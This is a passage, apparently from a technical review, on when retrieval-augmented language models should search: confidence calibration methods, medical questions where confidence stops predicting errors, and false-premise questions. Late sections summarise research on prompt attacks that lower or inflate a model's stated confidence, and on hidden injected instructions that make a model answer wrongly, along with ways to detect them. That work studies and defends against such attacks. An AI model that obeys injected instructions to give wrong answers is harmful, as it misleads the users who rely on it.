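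Conformal thresholds can also be too strict after a shift. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used them to decide which answers a model could give while keeping its error rate below a limit. For Qwen and Gemma models, no answers on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, passed a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A trigger with that threshold would search every time. On TriviaQA, no answers passed whether the thresholds were set on Natural Questions or on TriviaQA itself. The failure therefore can't be due to the transfer, although the paper concludes from it that thresholds can't transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA.

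### Learning confidence from pairs of answers

Zollo and colleagues' method, BASC, needs neither labels nor repeated sampling during use. It works in four steps:

1. For each unlabelled question in a calibration set, have the model answer twice.
2. Give the first answer a confidence score, and record whether the second answer agrees with it.
3. Use isotonic regression to convert scores into rates of agreement. If the second answer agrees for 60% of the answers that score around 0.8, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.6.
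4. In use, have the model answer once and convert the score of that answer.

The score can be the average token probability or the output of a small model trained to predict agreement from the language model's internal state. The researchers prove that, with enough calibration questions, the converted score approaches the true rate of agreement. The proof assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, and it doesn't cover whether the answers are correct.

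The method was tested on reasoning models after being moved between languages, between two sets of mathematics problems, and between three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average calibration error after each kind of move. The approach in the bottom row samples 100 more answers to every new question, so it needs no calibration set.

| Confidence score | New language | New mathematics set | New factual set |
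|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, corrected with BASC | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected with BASC | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

A correction fitted on one mathematics set made the token probabilities worse on another. The learned score did better in all three cases, though only slightly better than the uncorrected probabilities on mathematics. On factual questions, the error was still 0.141 with 100 samples, probably because models often repeat the same wrong fact.

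Since BASC needs no labels, a designer could refit it on users' questions when the topics change. Refitting would correct for changes in how often the model's answers agree, but not for a growing share of errors that the model repeats.

### Training a model to state its confidence

CALIBER trains the model itself to give better confidence estimates. The model states its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. During training, it attempts each problem several times. The reward for the first estimate depends on how close it is to the share of attempts that succeed. The second estimate, $p$, earns a reward of $1-(p-1)^2$ if that particular answer is right and $1-p^2$ if it is wrong. For example, stating 0.9 earns 0.99 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. Over many answers, the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right.

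Finlay and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, then tested them on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). The table compares CALIBER with training that rewards only correct answers, using the confidence estimates made after answering.

| Test, 30B model | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, CALIBER | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, CALIBER |
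|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.528 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.673 |

Unlike recalibration, the training improved the ranking of answers as well as their confidence values, and the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data. CALIBER ranked answers better on TriviaQA than on mathematics, but its calibration error there was five times as high. A threshold set on mathematics could therefore still miss its target on trivia.

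CALIBER left the model poorly calibrated on SimpleQA. The model answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.399 implies an average stated confidence of up to 45%. A system that searches when confidence is below 75% would probably search for most of these questions. With correctness-only training, average confidence was about 99%, so the same system would almost never search. With the 30B model on SimpleQA, a simpler method that asks for confidence only once had a lower calibration error (0.374) than CALIBER, but also a lower AUROC.

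Developers can also train a separate model to estimate confidence, which leaves the answering model unchanged. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained such an estimator and then used it on versions of the answering model from other stages of training. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893, and calibration error between 0.092 and 0.119. Designers therefore may not need to retrain the estimator after every small update, but a different model or a new kind of post-training would be a larger change.

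### How many new labels a threshold needs

The most direct fix is to label some of the new questions and reset the threshold on them. The new threshold's precision depends on how many wrong answers the sample contains. If a designer labels 100 questions and the model gets 30 wrong, a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors will miss that target by about 6 percentage points on average, from chance alone. For Llama's semantic entropy, this is hardly better than keeping the threshold from mathematics, which missed by 7 points on average across all targets. For P(True), the mathematics threshold missed by 25 points, so even 100 labels would be a large improvement.

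A designer can also combine old and new data. *BUDDY* recalibrates a model using a large existing dataset and a small sample of the questions the model receives in use, if the two involve the same task and partly overlap. In the tests that transferred conformal thresholds between MMLU-Pro and ARC Challenge, the old questions helped somewhat, but the researchers still needed labelled examples from the new set.

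## Specialist medical questions, where confidence stopped predicting errors

On some questions, a model's confidence says almost nothing about whether its answer is right. She, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*. On licensing exam questions, the confidence of the open model Qwen2.5-32B separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and searching added only 2.4 points to accuracy. On harder specialist questions, confidence separated them no better than chance, and searching added 11.2 points. The researchers recommend searching for every question in medical fields where nobody has validated the confidence signal.

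### Three sets of medical questions

She and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets. MedQA has US medical licensing questions with four options. The health and biology part of MMLU-Pro has three to ten options. MedXpertQA has ten options and draws partly on the board exams US doctors take to qualify as specialists. The model answered each question once without documents and once with the five closest matches from a collection of 10,000 documents. They measured its confidence by the margin, the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely.

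| | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without searching | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Right when always searching | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |
| Wrong answers that searching corrected | 23 of 139 (17%) | 11 of 96 (11%) | 66 of 426 (15%) |
| Right answers that searching made wrong | 17 of 361 (5%) | 13 of 404 (3%) | 13 of 74 (18%) |

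Searching corrected about the same share of wrong answers on MedXpertQA as on MedQA. The gain was larger on MedXpertQA because the model had three times as many wrong answers to correct. One would expect a large gain on a harder set, so the surprising result is the fall in AUROC.

Other signals did no better on a sample of 200 specialist questions. The margin, the probability of the top option, the entropy over the options and the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 all had an AUROC of about 0.39. Agreement among five sampled answers reached only 0.522 because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

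### Poor ranking and excessive confidence

She and colleagues conclude that the signal is absent and not merely miscalibrated, because none of their four attempts to correct the margin raised its AUROC above 0.507. Two of the corrections could not have helped, since one only reversed the order of the scores and the other kept it. The remaining two gave more weight to questions that resembled MedQA, which could have changed the order but barely affected the result.

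The conclusion still holds for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. With only 74 right answers, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true value probably lies between 0.43 and 0.58. Confidence may carry a weak signal, but it wouldn't be much use as a trigger.

But a model that can't rank its answers can still trigger the right searches. If it gave every specialist answer a confidence of 15%, its AUROC would be 0.5, but any sensible threshold would trigger a search every time, and accuracy would reach 26.0%. If it gave every answer 90%, with the same AUROC, the system would never search and accuracy would stay at 14.8%. These two models differ only in calibration. She and colleagues don't report average confidence or calibration error, and they use "well calibrated" to describe a high AUROC.

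Ranking matters little for accuracy here, as the counts in the table show. Under the rule for when to search, with *f* = 0.155, *b* = 0.176 and *c* = 0.05, the system should search when the chance of error exceeds 68%. The average chance of error is 85%, so searching for everything is a good policy even without ranking. A perfect trigger would beat it by at most 2.6 points, because searching turned only 13 of the 500 answers from right to wrong. Better ranking would mainly reduce the number of searches. Accuracy falls much more, by about 11 points, if the system never searches, which happens when confidence is too high.

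In one experiment, training lowered a model's confidence without making it a better guide to which answers were wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on the image version of MedXpertQA, where it answered 23.8% of questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.656, which implies an average stated confidence of about 89% if nearly all of the error was overconfidence. The training, which partly works by penalising confidence far from 50%, reduced the error to 0.184. Average confidence can then have been no higher than about 42%, so a trigger set at 75% would probably search for most questions. The AUROC was 0.486 before training and 0.514 after it, so confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, which would score about 0.5.

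Sampling agreement can also be too high on the text questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 29% of the specialist questions in MedXpertQA, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of questions, and only 13.4% of those answers were wrong. A system that searched only when samples disagreed would skip the search for about 290 of every 1,000 MedXpertQA questions and get about 229 of them wrong.

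### Figures that disagree

Several numbers in the study by She and colleagues do not fit together:

- The AUROC of the margin on MedXpertQA is 0.506 in the main results, 0.391 in the test of five signals and 0.45 in a comparison across datasets. The second figure comes from 200 questions, of which the model probably answered about 30 correctly, so its standard error is nearly 0.06.
- The counts of corrected and spoiled answers don't match the reported gains. On MedXpertQA, 66 corrected and 13 spoiled answers give a gain of 10.6 points, not 11.2. The counts give 1.2 points instead of 2.4 on MedQA, and a loss of 0.4 instead of 1.4 on MMLU-Pro.
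- In the test of five signals, the confidence triggers scored between 17.5% and 19.0%, while always searching scored 27.0%. The researchers say they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 and kept the best. A threshold of 1 means searching practically every time, so the best result should have been about 27%.

The last discrepancy matters most. Another table in the same study lists 1 as the best threshold for the margin, with a search for every question and an accuracy of 26.0%. The lower scores must therefore come from a different threshold. If that threshold came from easier questions, the lower scores would be direct evidence that a borrowed threshold triggers too few searches, but the study does not identify its source.

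The test of five signals also included searching at random, which scored 19.4%. If the model scored about 15% without searching, that score corresponds to searching on just over a third of the questions. The confidence triggers scored up to 1.9 points lower than random searching, a difference of about four questions, too small to show that they were worse.

The main result still holds. The gain from searching is large whether it is 53 questions or 56, and confidence would not be a useful trigger at any of the AUROC values. But the claim that higher confidence went with wrong answers is weak, because it is based on the smaller samples and the pattern does not appear in the main results.

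### Five larger models

She and her colleagues repeated the test with five much larger models, using 200 questions from each set, and asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives accuracy without searching, followed by the AUROC of stated confidence.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
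| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

In three of the models, confidence ranked licensing answers well but specialist answers much less well. Kimi-K2.6's confidence gave no useful signal on any set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall from 0.542 to 0.408 is uncertain because it got only eight MedQA questions wrong, which gives the first figure a standard error of about 0.1. Qwen3.7-Plus's confidence still ranked specialist answers somewhat better than chance.

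Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. The three models whose confidence predicted errors well on MedQA did much worse at this on MMLU-Pro, even though they still answered about nine in ten questions correctly. For Qwen2.5-32B, whose confidence came from token probabilities, AUROC was higher on MMLU-Pro than on the other two sets.

The larger models may also have had better confidence signals that the test didn't use. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen letter for nine models on 2,522 licensing questions. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better for every model. Its AUROC was 0.87 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence, and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.58. But token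 probability also failed with Qwen2.5-32B on specialist questions, so it might not have helped with the larger models.

The study does not report these five models' accuracy with retrieval, so it supports only half of the paradox for them. It leaves open whether searching would improve their specialist answers.

### How the questions and documents were chosen

MedXpertQA is harder than an ordinary collection of specialist questions because Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) removed every text question that any of three small language models answered correctly in all four attempts. This cut the set from 5,013 questions to 2,612. One of the three models was Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the model that She and colleagues tested. Removing questions that a model reliably gets right probably lowered the AUROC, because high confidence is justified on those questions. Doctors' own questions would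 include many of these easier cases.

The ten-option format also limits how well any confidence signal could predict errors. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, not far below the model's 14.8%. Suppose the model could reliably answer 27 of the 500 questions and guessed the rest at random, getting about 47 more right by chance. Nothing in its output would distinguish these correct guesses from wrong ones, so even a signal that perfectly identified the 27 reliable answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. The measured 0.506 is well below that, but 0.68 is a fairer comparison than the 0.781 on MedQA.

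Multiple-choice questions should otherwise suit a confidence signal, since Kadavath and colleagues found that a model was best calibrated when it could see lettered options. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many of MedXpertQA's wrong options and were told to make them challenging for medical experts. Such options may attract a model more strongly than anything it would have thought of itself. In open-ended use, a model has no options to choose from, so its confidence could predict errors better or worse.

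The 10,000 documents raise a different doubt because they came from the MedQA training set, a set of exam questions and answers. The researchers chose it partly to imitate a hospital whose library doesn't match its doctors' questions, but they don't explain what each document contained. If the documents were old exam questions, some of the gain could have come from close matches with the test questions, because MedXpertQA also draws on US licensing exams. An old exam question would also make a poor citation, even if it led the model to the right answer. The 11.2-point gain is therefore weak evidence of what searching medical literature would add.

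### Results from other medical fields

In other studies, confidence also ranks answers less well on harder medical questions, but it rarely fails completely. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that the AUROC of the model Jev's confidence was 0.844 on MetaMedQA, 0.778 on PubMedQA and 0.645 on DiagnosisArena, a set of diagnostic cases. Every model in that study was overconfident on every set, by 5.8 to 13.6 points for Jev and 8.4 to 16.0 points for GPT-6 Sol. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability ranked answers better in more accurate models. On mainland China's licensing exam, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.56 for the smaller Phi-3-Mini.

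Stated confidence gives mixed results within single specialties:

- On gastroenterology questions, *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) found an AUROC below 0.7 for every model, and the models often gave similar confidence to right and wrong answers.
- On a Polish vascular surgery exam, GPT-4o answered 73.3% of questions correctly, and *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* found no strong link between its confidence and its accuracy.
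- On a Polish exam in balneology (treatment with mineral baths) and physical medicine, ChatGPT-5 answered 70.3% correctly. *Performance of the ChatGPT-5 Language Model in Solving a Specialty Examination* found that it was more often right when it stated higher confidence.
- On an obstetrics and gynaecology exam, *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro* found no significant link, but the model made only four errors, too few to reveal one.

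The two exams with similar accuracy gave opposite results, so a designer can't judge from accuracy alone whether confidence will predict errors. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which measured semantic entropy across clinical specialties, found that some small, inaccurate models ranked their answers well while some larger, more accurate ones did worse.

Calibration also varies between medical subjects. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 questions from each of 20 medical subjects. Average calibration error was lowest for skin diseases, at 0.041, and highest for social and preventive medicine, at 0.141, where the models were overconfident. A designer who checked only the overall average would miss this threefold difference. The researchers did not control for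 difficulty, so the subject itself may not be the cause.

### The case for searching by default

She and her colleagues recommend testing a trigger on the hardest questions available and distrusting any signal with an AUROC below 0.55. A system could use confidence to decide when to search in fields where the trigger has passed such a test, and search every time in other fields. They argue that skipping a search can miss information a patient needs, while an unnecessary search usually only adds time.

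Some broader evidence favours searching. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.35. That would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57%, or from 80% to about 84%.

But as in other fields, unnecessary searches can make medical answers worse. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts judge the passages retrieved for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the passages contained information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. With these passages, the share of GPT-4o's responses without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. In one case, a question about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer. For both models, fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited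 were relevant.

Retrieval did the most harm to the strongest models. On five sets of medical questions, including MedXpertQA, ordinary retrieval raised average accuracy by 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 2.6 points for GPT-5.4. On published clinical cases, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points. Better queries and filtering out irrelevant passages raised Llama's gain to 6.6 points and reduced GPT-5.4's losses to about 1 point on both the question sets and the clinical cases.

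Searching by default therefore makes sense for a model that gets most of the questions in a field wrong, as Qwen2.5-32B did, but it could do more harm than a poor trigger if the model gets most of them right. Kim and colleagues advise designers to compare answers with and without retrieval on questions like those they expect, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model, search engine or document collection changes.

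A small comparison can detect a large benefit but not a small loss. Searching changed whether the answer was right for about 16% of the specialist questions. At that rate, a designer with 100 labelled questions could measure the effect of searching with a standard error of about 4 points, which is usually enough to detect an 11-point gain. The designer would need more than 900 questions for a 2.6-point loss to exceed two standard errors. Until that many are available, searching by default is reasonable for a weak model, but the right choice for a strong model remains uncertain.

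74% of Qwen2.5-32B's specialist answers were wrong even when it searched for every question. Passing these answers on would be dangerous. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. A system that performs this badly should withhold its answers and refer the questions to a clinician.

To decide which answers to withhold, Wang and colleagues developed a test that doesn't rely on agreement. When all eight samples agree, their system searches for evidence against the shared answer and asks the model again with that evidence in the prompt. Across three sets of medical questions, Qwen3-8B changed between 14.0% and 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The retrieved evidence seems to have caused these changes. On MedQA, the model changed none of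 its 746 unanimous answers when told to argue the other side but given no documents, and only 1.0% of the wrong ones when given irrelevant documents.

The test is slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question on MedQA, and most wrong answers passed it. The researchers also had to choose a separate threshold for each question set, because no threshold chosen on MedQA and MMLU-Pro together met their error limits. They did not report results for this test on MedXpertQA.

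## False premises, misconceptions and instructions to sound confident

Specialist medical questions are hard, but a model can also make confident errors on easy subjects because of how someone words the question. Three kinds of wording cause different problems for a trigger:

- "Why do floppy disks have higher storage capacity than USB drives?" has a false premise, so no explanation can be right.
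- "How much of their brain do people use?" assumes nothing false, but it invites a popular misconception, that the answer is 10%.
- A sound question can come with added text that changes how sure the model appears, such as an instruction to answer without hesitation.

### Why a false premise can get a high score

Because token probabilities depend on the question, a model asked why floppy disks hold more computes how likely each word is in a reply to that question. But the reply can be right only if the premise is true as well:

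$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{premise true}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{premise true})$$

At best, a confidence score estimates the probability that a reply is right if the question's premise is true. If that probability is 0.9 and the premise has a 1% chance of being true, the reply has a 0.9% chance of being right. A system that searches only when the score is below 0.75 would still accept the reply.

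A standard floppy disk holds 1.44 megabytes, and a 64-gigabyte USB drive holds about 44,000 times as much. Suppose the model still writes, "Floppy disks have a higher storage capacity because they store data magnetically on a larger surface." For simplicity, this example treats each of the 16 words as one token. The first seven are easy to predict because they mostly repeat the question. If "magnetically" has a probability of 0.70 and every other word has 0.98, the length-normalised product is 0.96.

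The minimum probability is 0.70, so FLARE would search if its threshold were 0.8. But the low-probability word is one of the few true parts of the sentence, since floppy disks do store data magnetically. Deleting that word from the query would leave in the false claim about capacity. A concept check would test whether floppy disks store data magnetically, confirm it, and pass the sentence.

Sampling has a similar weakness because every sample answers the same question. If all ten samples give the magnetic explanation, the semantic entropy is 0, so the system doesn't search. If they give different explanations, the entropy rises and the system searches, but the samples disagree only about the reason, not the premise. A query copied from the question would also look for a reason, when the system needs a comparison of the two capacities.

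*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests why models overlook such premises. Models adopted an unsupported premise when they could use it in the answer, but not when it was equally plausible and had no use. The premise about floppy disks is usable because the whole explanation depends on it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

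### Confidence on real questions with false premises

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether confidence drops when a question has a false premise. Wagner gave 500 ordinary questions and 500 with false premises to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from CREPE, a collection of questions that people posted on the forum ELI5. AUROC here is the chance that a random ordinary question gets a higher score than a random false-premise one.

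| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Average token log-probability of the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True), asked after answering | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), asked directly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier using only the words of the question | 0.59 |
| Classifier using the model's internal state | 0.69–0.73 |

The first row means that a trigger based on token probabilities would search only slightly more often for false-premise questions than for ordinary ones. Asking about the premise directly helped a little with four models. But Qwen2.5-7B gave false-premise questions an average soundness score of 0.84, not far below the 0.93 it gave ordinary ones.

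Some unanswerable questions do lower confidence. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B for ordinary facts about invented countries, the model's confidence in its answers distinguished these questions from ones about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90. A made-up name is unfamiliar, so the model has no obvious way to continue. By contrast, "floppy disks" and "USB drives" are both familiar, and only the relation between them is wrong.

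On another dataset, SelfAware, classifiers trained on answer confidence separated unanswerable questions, including philosophical ones, from answerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. But the models got 58% to 72% of the answerable questions wrong, and their confidence in those answers was low too. Gemma's average confidence was about the same on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones it got wrong. A low-confidence trigger would therefore retrieve evidence for many of the unanswerable questions, despite the low AUROC.

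Models also differ in how often they accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model, which made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions. The implied rates for the Gemma and Llama models in the same test are 26.4% and 12.7%. The on-device model's confidence on ordinary factual questions stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy, so a trigger based on it would rarely start a search. Choosing a different model would probably help more than adjusting the trigger's threshold.

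### A test on questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong

Varshney and colleagues collected 50 false-premise questions, including the one about floppy disks, and wrote a counterpart with a true premise for each. Their system searched the web with the question as the query, then gave GPT-3.5 the results and prompted it to check whether the question's assumptions were correct. If the answer was no, the system rewrote the question before answering it. For example, it changed "Why does Mars have three moons?" to "Why does Mars have two moons?"

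With search results but no premise check, GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 50 questions correctly (24%). With the check and rewrite, it answered 38 correctly (76%). Retrieved documents alone therefore did not stop the model from accepting most of the false premises.

The researchers chose these questions because GPT-3.5 had answered all of them incorrectly, so the percentages show how well the method repaired known failures, not how often it would help with users' questions. GPT-3.5 might also have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt without help. The system searched every time, so the test doesn't show whether a confidence trigger would have prompted a search for these questions.

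The rewriting had mixed results. The system changed "Why does Bangladesh have the highest population in the world?" to a question about the highest population growth rate, which also had a false premise. It changed a question about why the US has the lowest happiness index to one about why Americans have become less happy. The researchers counted this as a success, although the new question is different and assumes that happiness has declined.

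The system reworded six of the 50 sound questions without changing their meaning. With a sample that small, the true rate of harmful rewrites could still be as high as about 6%.

### Popular misconceptions

The question of how much of the brain people use contains no false premise, but a model may still answer it wrongly because the popular misconception appeared often in its training data. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) consists of questions of this kind.

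*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with five samples per question. Entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. Four matching answers and one different answer give an entropy of 0.50 when each group's probability is its share of the samples, so all five samples probably agreed on most questions, whether they were right or wrong.

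Classifiers that read the model's internal state did much better in the same study, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. Kadavath and colleagues had also found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the model could see lettered options. Both results suggest that a model can have information about an error that doesn't appear in its free-form answers. A system that has only the text of the answers can't use the internal state, but it can ask the model to choose between the popular answer and an alternative.

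A search would probably find the right answer to the question about the brain easily, because many pages correct the 10% myth and the question doesn't bias the query. Retrieval would therefore help a lot, but a confidence trigger is unlikely to start the search. When a question contains a false premise, the trigger can fail in the same way, and the search can also fail because its query repeats the premise.

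### Instructions to sound confident

Bakman and colleagues also tested how added text affects 19 uncertainty scores. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K and added an instruction to answer confidently. They evaluated the scores with the prediction rejection ratio, which depends on how quickly accuracy rises as a system discards the most uncertain answers. The ratio is 0 when answers are ranked at random and 1 when their uncertainty ranking is perfect.

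The instruction lowered the ratio for many of the methods. With GPT-4o-mini, it hurt scores based on token probabilities the most and agreement between samples less.

The two models received different instructions, so their results are not directly comparable. Llama-3-8B got a general request to sound sure. GPT-4o-mini's instruction came from an automated search that tried 15 rounds of wording on 150 trivia questions and kept the version that weakened three chosen scores the most. Agreement between samples held up better even though two of those three scores measured it.

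A likely reason is that the instruction changes how the model words a guess more than the guess itself. "I think it's Lyon" may become "It is certainly Lyon", which changes the token probabilities. But if the model is guessing, another sample can still be "Paris".

Like AUROC, the rejection ratio can stay the same when a trigger gets worse. If an instruction raised confidences of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, the ratio wouldn't change, but a system that searches when confidence is below 0.75 would go from two searches to none.

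This can happen without an attacker, for example if a company tells its chatbot to sound authoritative as a matter of style. The chatbot's designers should then set the threshold with that instruction in the prompt, and set it again whenever they change the instruction.

### Attacks that lower stated confidence

Changes to a prompt can also make a model appear less sure. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes that lowered the confidence a model stated. Some attacks altered words in the question, and others added a string of words to the system prompt. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA.

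Among the word-altering attacks with a reported overall average, the most effective combined synonyms, swapped words and deletions. It lowered stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions, and changed 42.0% of the answers that had been right. Larger models were somewhat less affected. On GPT-4o, the same attack lowered confidence on 37.9% of questions, by 11.1 points on average, and changed 13.3% of the right answers.

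The added strings had less consistent effects. In the worst case, one lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points, but the average reduction across all tests was 10.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Random words about uncertainty lowered confidence by an average of only 0.3 and 0.8 points.

These attacks succeed by trying many changes and keeping the ones that lower confidence. This may explain why even typing errors could lower confidence in these attacks, although random typing errors had little effect in the tests by Bakman and colleagues. When Obadinma and Zhu used existing attacks that did not target confidence, confidence fell by no more than 5%.

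Stated confidence also depended little on the content of the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from a question one after another, average confidence changed by less than 15%, even when most of the question was gone. But phrases that asked the model to state its confidence differently caused very large shifts. Confidence that behaves this way is a poor basis for deciding when to search.

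Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They expected these to have less effect because stated confidence was already high. GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged between 93% and 97% on all three datasets when it gave only an answer and a confidence level.

### Injected falsehoods can raise uncertainty

Some attacks that make a model answer wrongly also make it less certain, which could help a system detect them. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which software between the user and the model secretly adds text to a question. They tested seven models on questions that each model could answer correctly without the added text. The added text was an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated statement.

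The table shows average token entropy on TriviaQA for three of the models, with the share of answers that were still right in brackets.

| Model | No added text | Instruction to answer wrongly | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 (75.1%) | 0.33 (61.2%) | 0.48 (82.0%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (27.5%) | 0.22 (36.4%) | 0.25 (70.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (56.8%) | 0.19 (30.8%) | 0.28 (76.4%) |

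Telling the models to answer wrongly more than doubled the entropy for all three. A question has many wrong answers, so a model that follows the instruction can split its probability among them. A false statement instead gives the model one specific wrong answer to copy. It turned more than two-thirds of Phi-3.5-mini's answers wrong, but the model's entropy fell slightly. On HotpotQA, entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and only 31.4% of the answers remained right.

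Across all the attacks, wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty than right ones. Fastowski and colleagues used this to train classifiers that detect added text from entropy and two other measures of token probability. Classifiers for a single kind of attack averaged an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the attack, but one trained to detect all three averaged only 0.59. A deployed system would usually need the general version, since its operators wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

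The higher figures may also overstate how well the classifiers detect attacks. The answers without added text were all correct, so a classifier could score well by detecting wrong answers rather than attacks. Detecting wrong answers would still be useful for triggering a search, but the classifier would also need testing on questions that the model gets wrong without any attack.

### The cost of hidden doubt and false doubt

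A prompt tends to hide a model's doubt when it gives the model one particular thing to say, as a false premise or a false statement does, or when it asks the model to sound sure. It tends to create doubt when it leaves many possible answers open or disrupts a question the model could have answered. The system leaves errors unchecked in the first case and runs unnecessary searches in the second.

False doubt can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on a group of questions, but a change in wording lowers its stated confidence below the threshold. With the earlier values of *f* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, searching would correct 5% of the answers and turn another 9% from right to wrong. Over 1,000 questions, the system would run 1,000 searches and get 40 fewer answers right.

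Some of the doubt caused by the attacks on stated confidence was justified, however. Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence dropped most on questions where the answer also changed. If the answer changed from right to wrong, a search would be worthwhile.

### Checking the premise first

A system can look for false premises before it answers, as Varshney and colleagues' did. But in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that caught more false premises usually did worse on ordinary questions. Most such methods extract the premises from a question and check each one. The researchers tested the checking step on its own, using premises from Syn-QA², a set of artificial questions about Wikidata facts, and Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer.

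| Checker and evidence | Syn-QA²: false premises rejected | Syn-QA²: true premises accepted | Cancer: false premises rejected | Cancer: true premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% | 94.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four passages | 96.7% | 32.0% | 97.0% | 12.9% |

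The checkers rejected nearly all the false premises, but most checkers also rejected more than half of the true ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that checkers too often reject a premise because they can't find proof. MiniCheck, the support check described earlier, accepted only 40.3% of the true premises in Syn-QA² with four passages.

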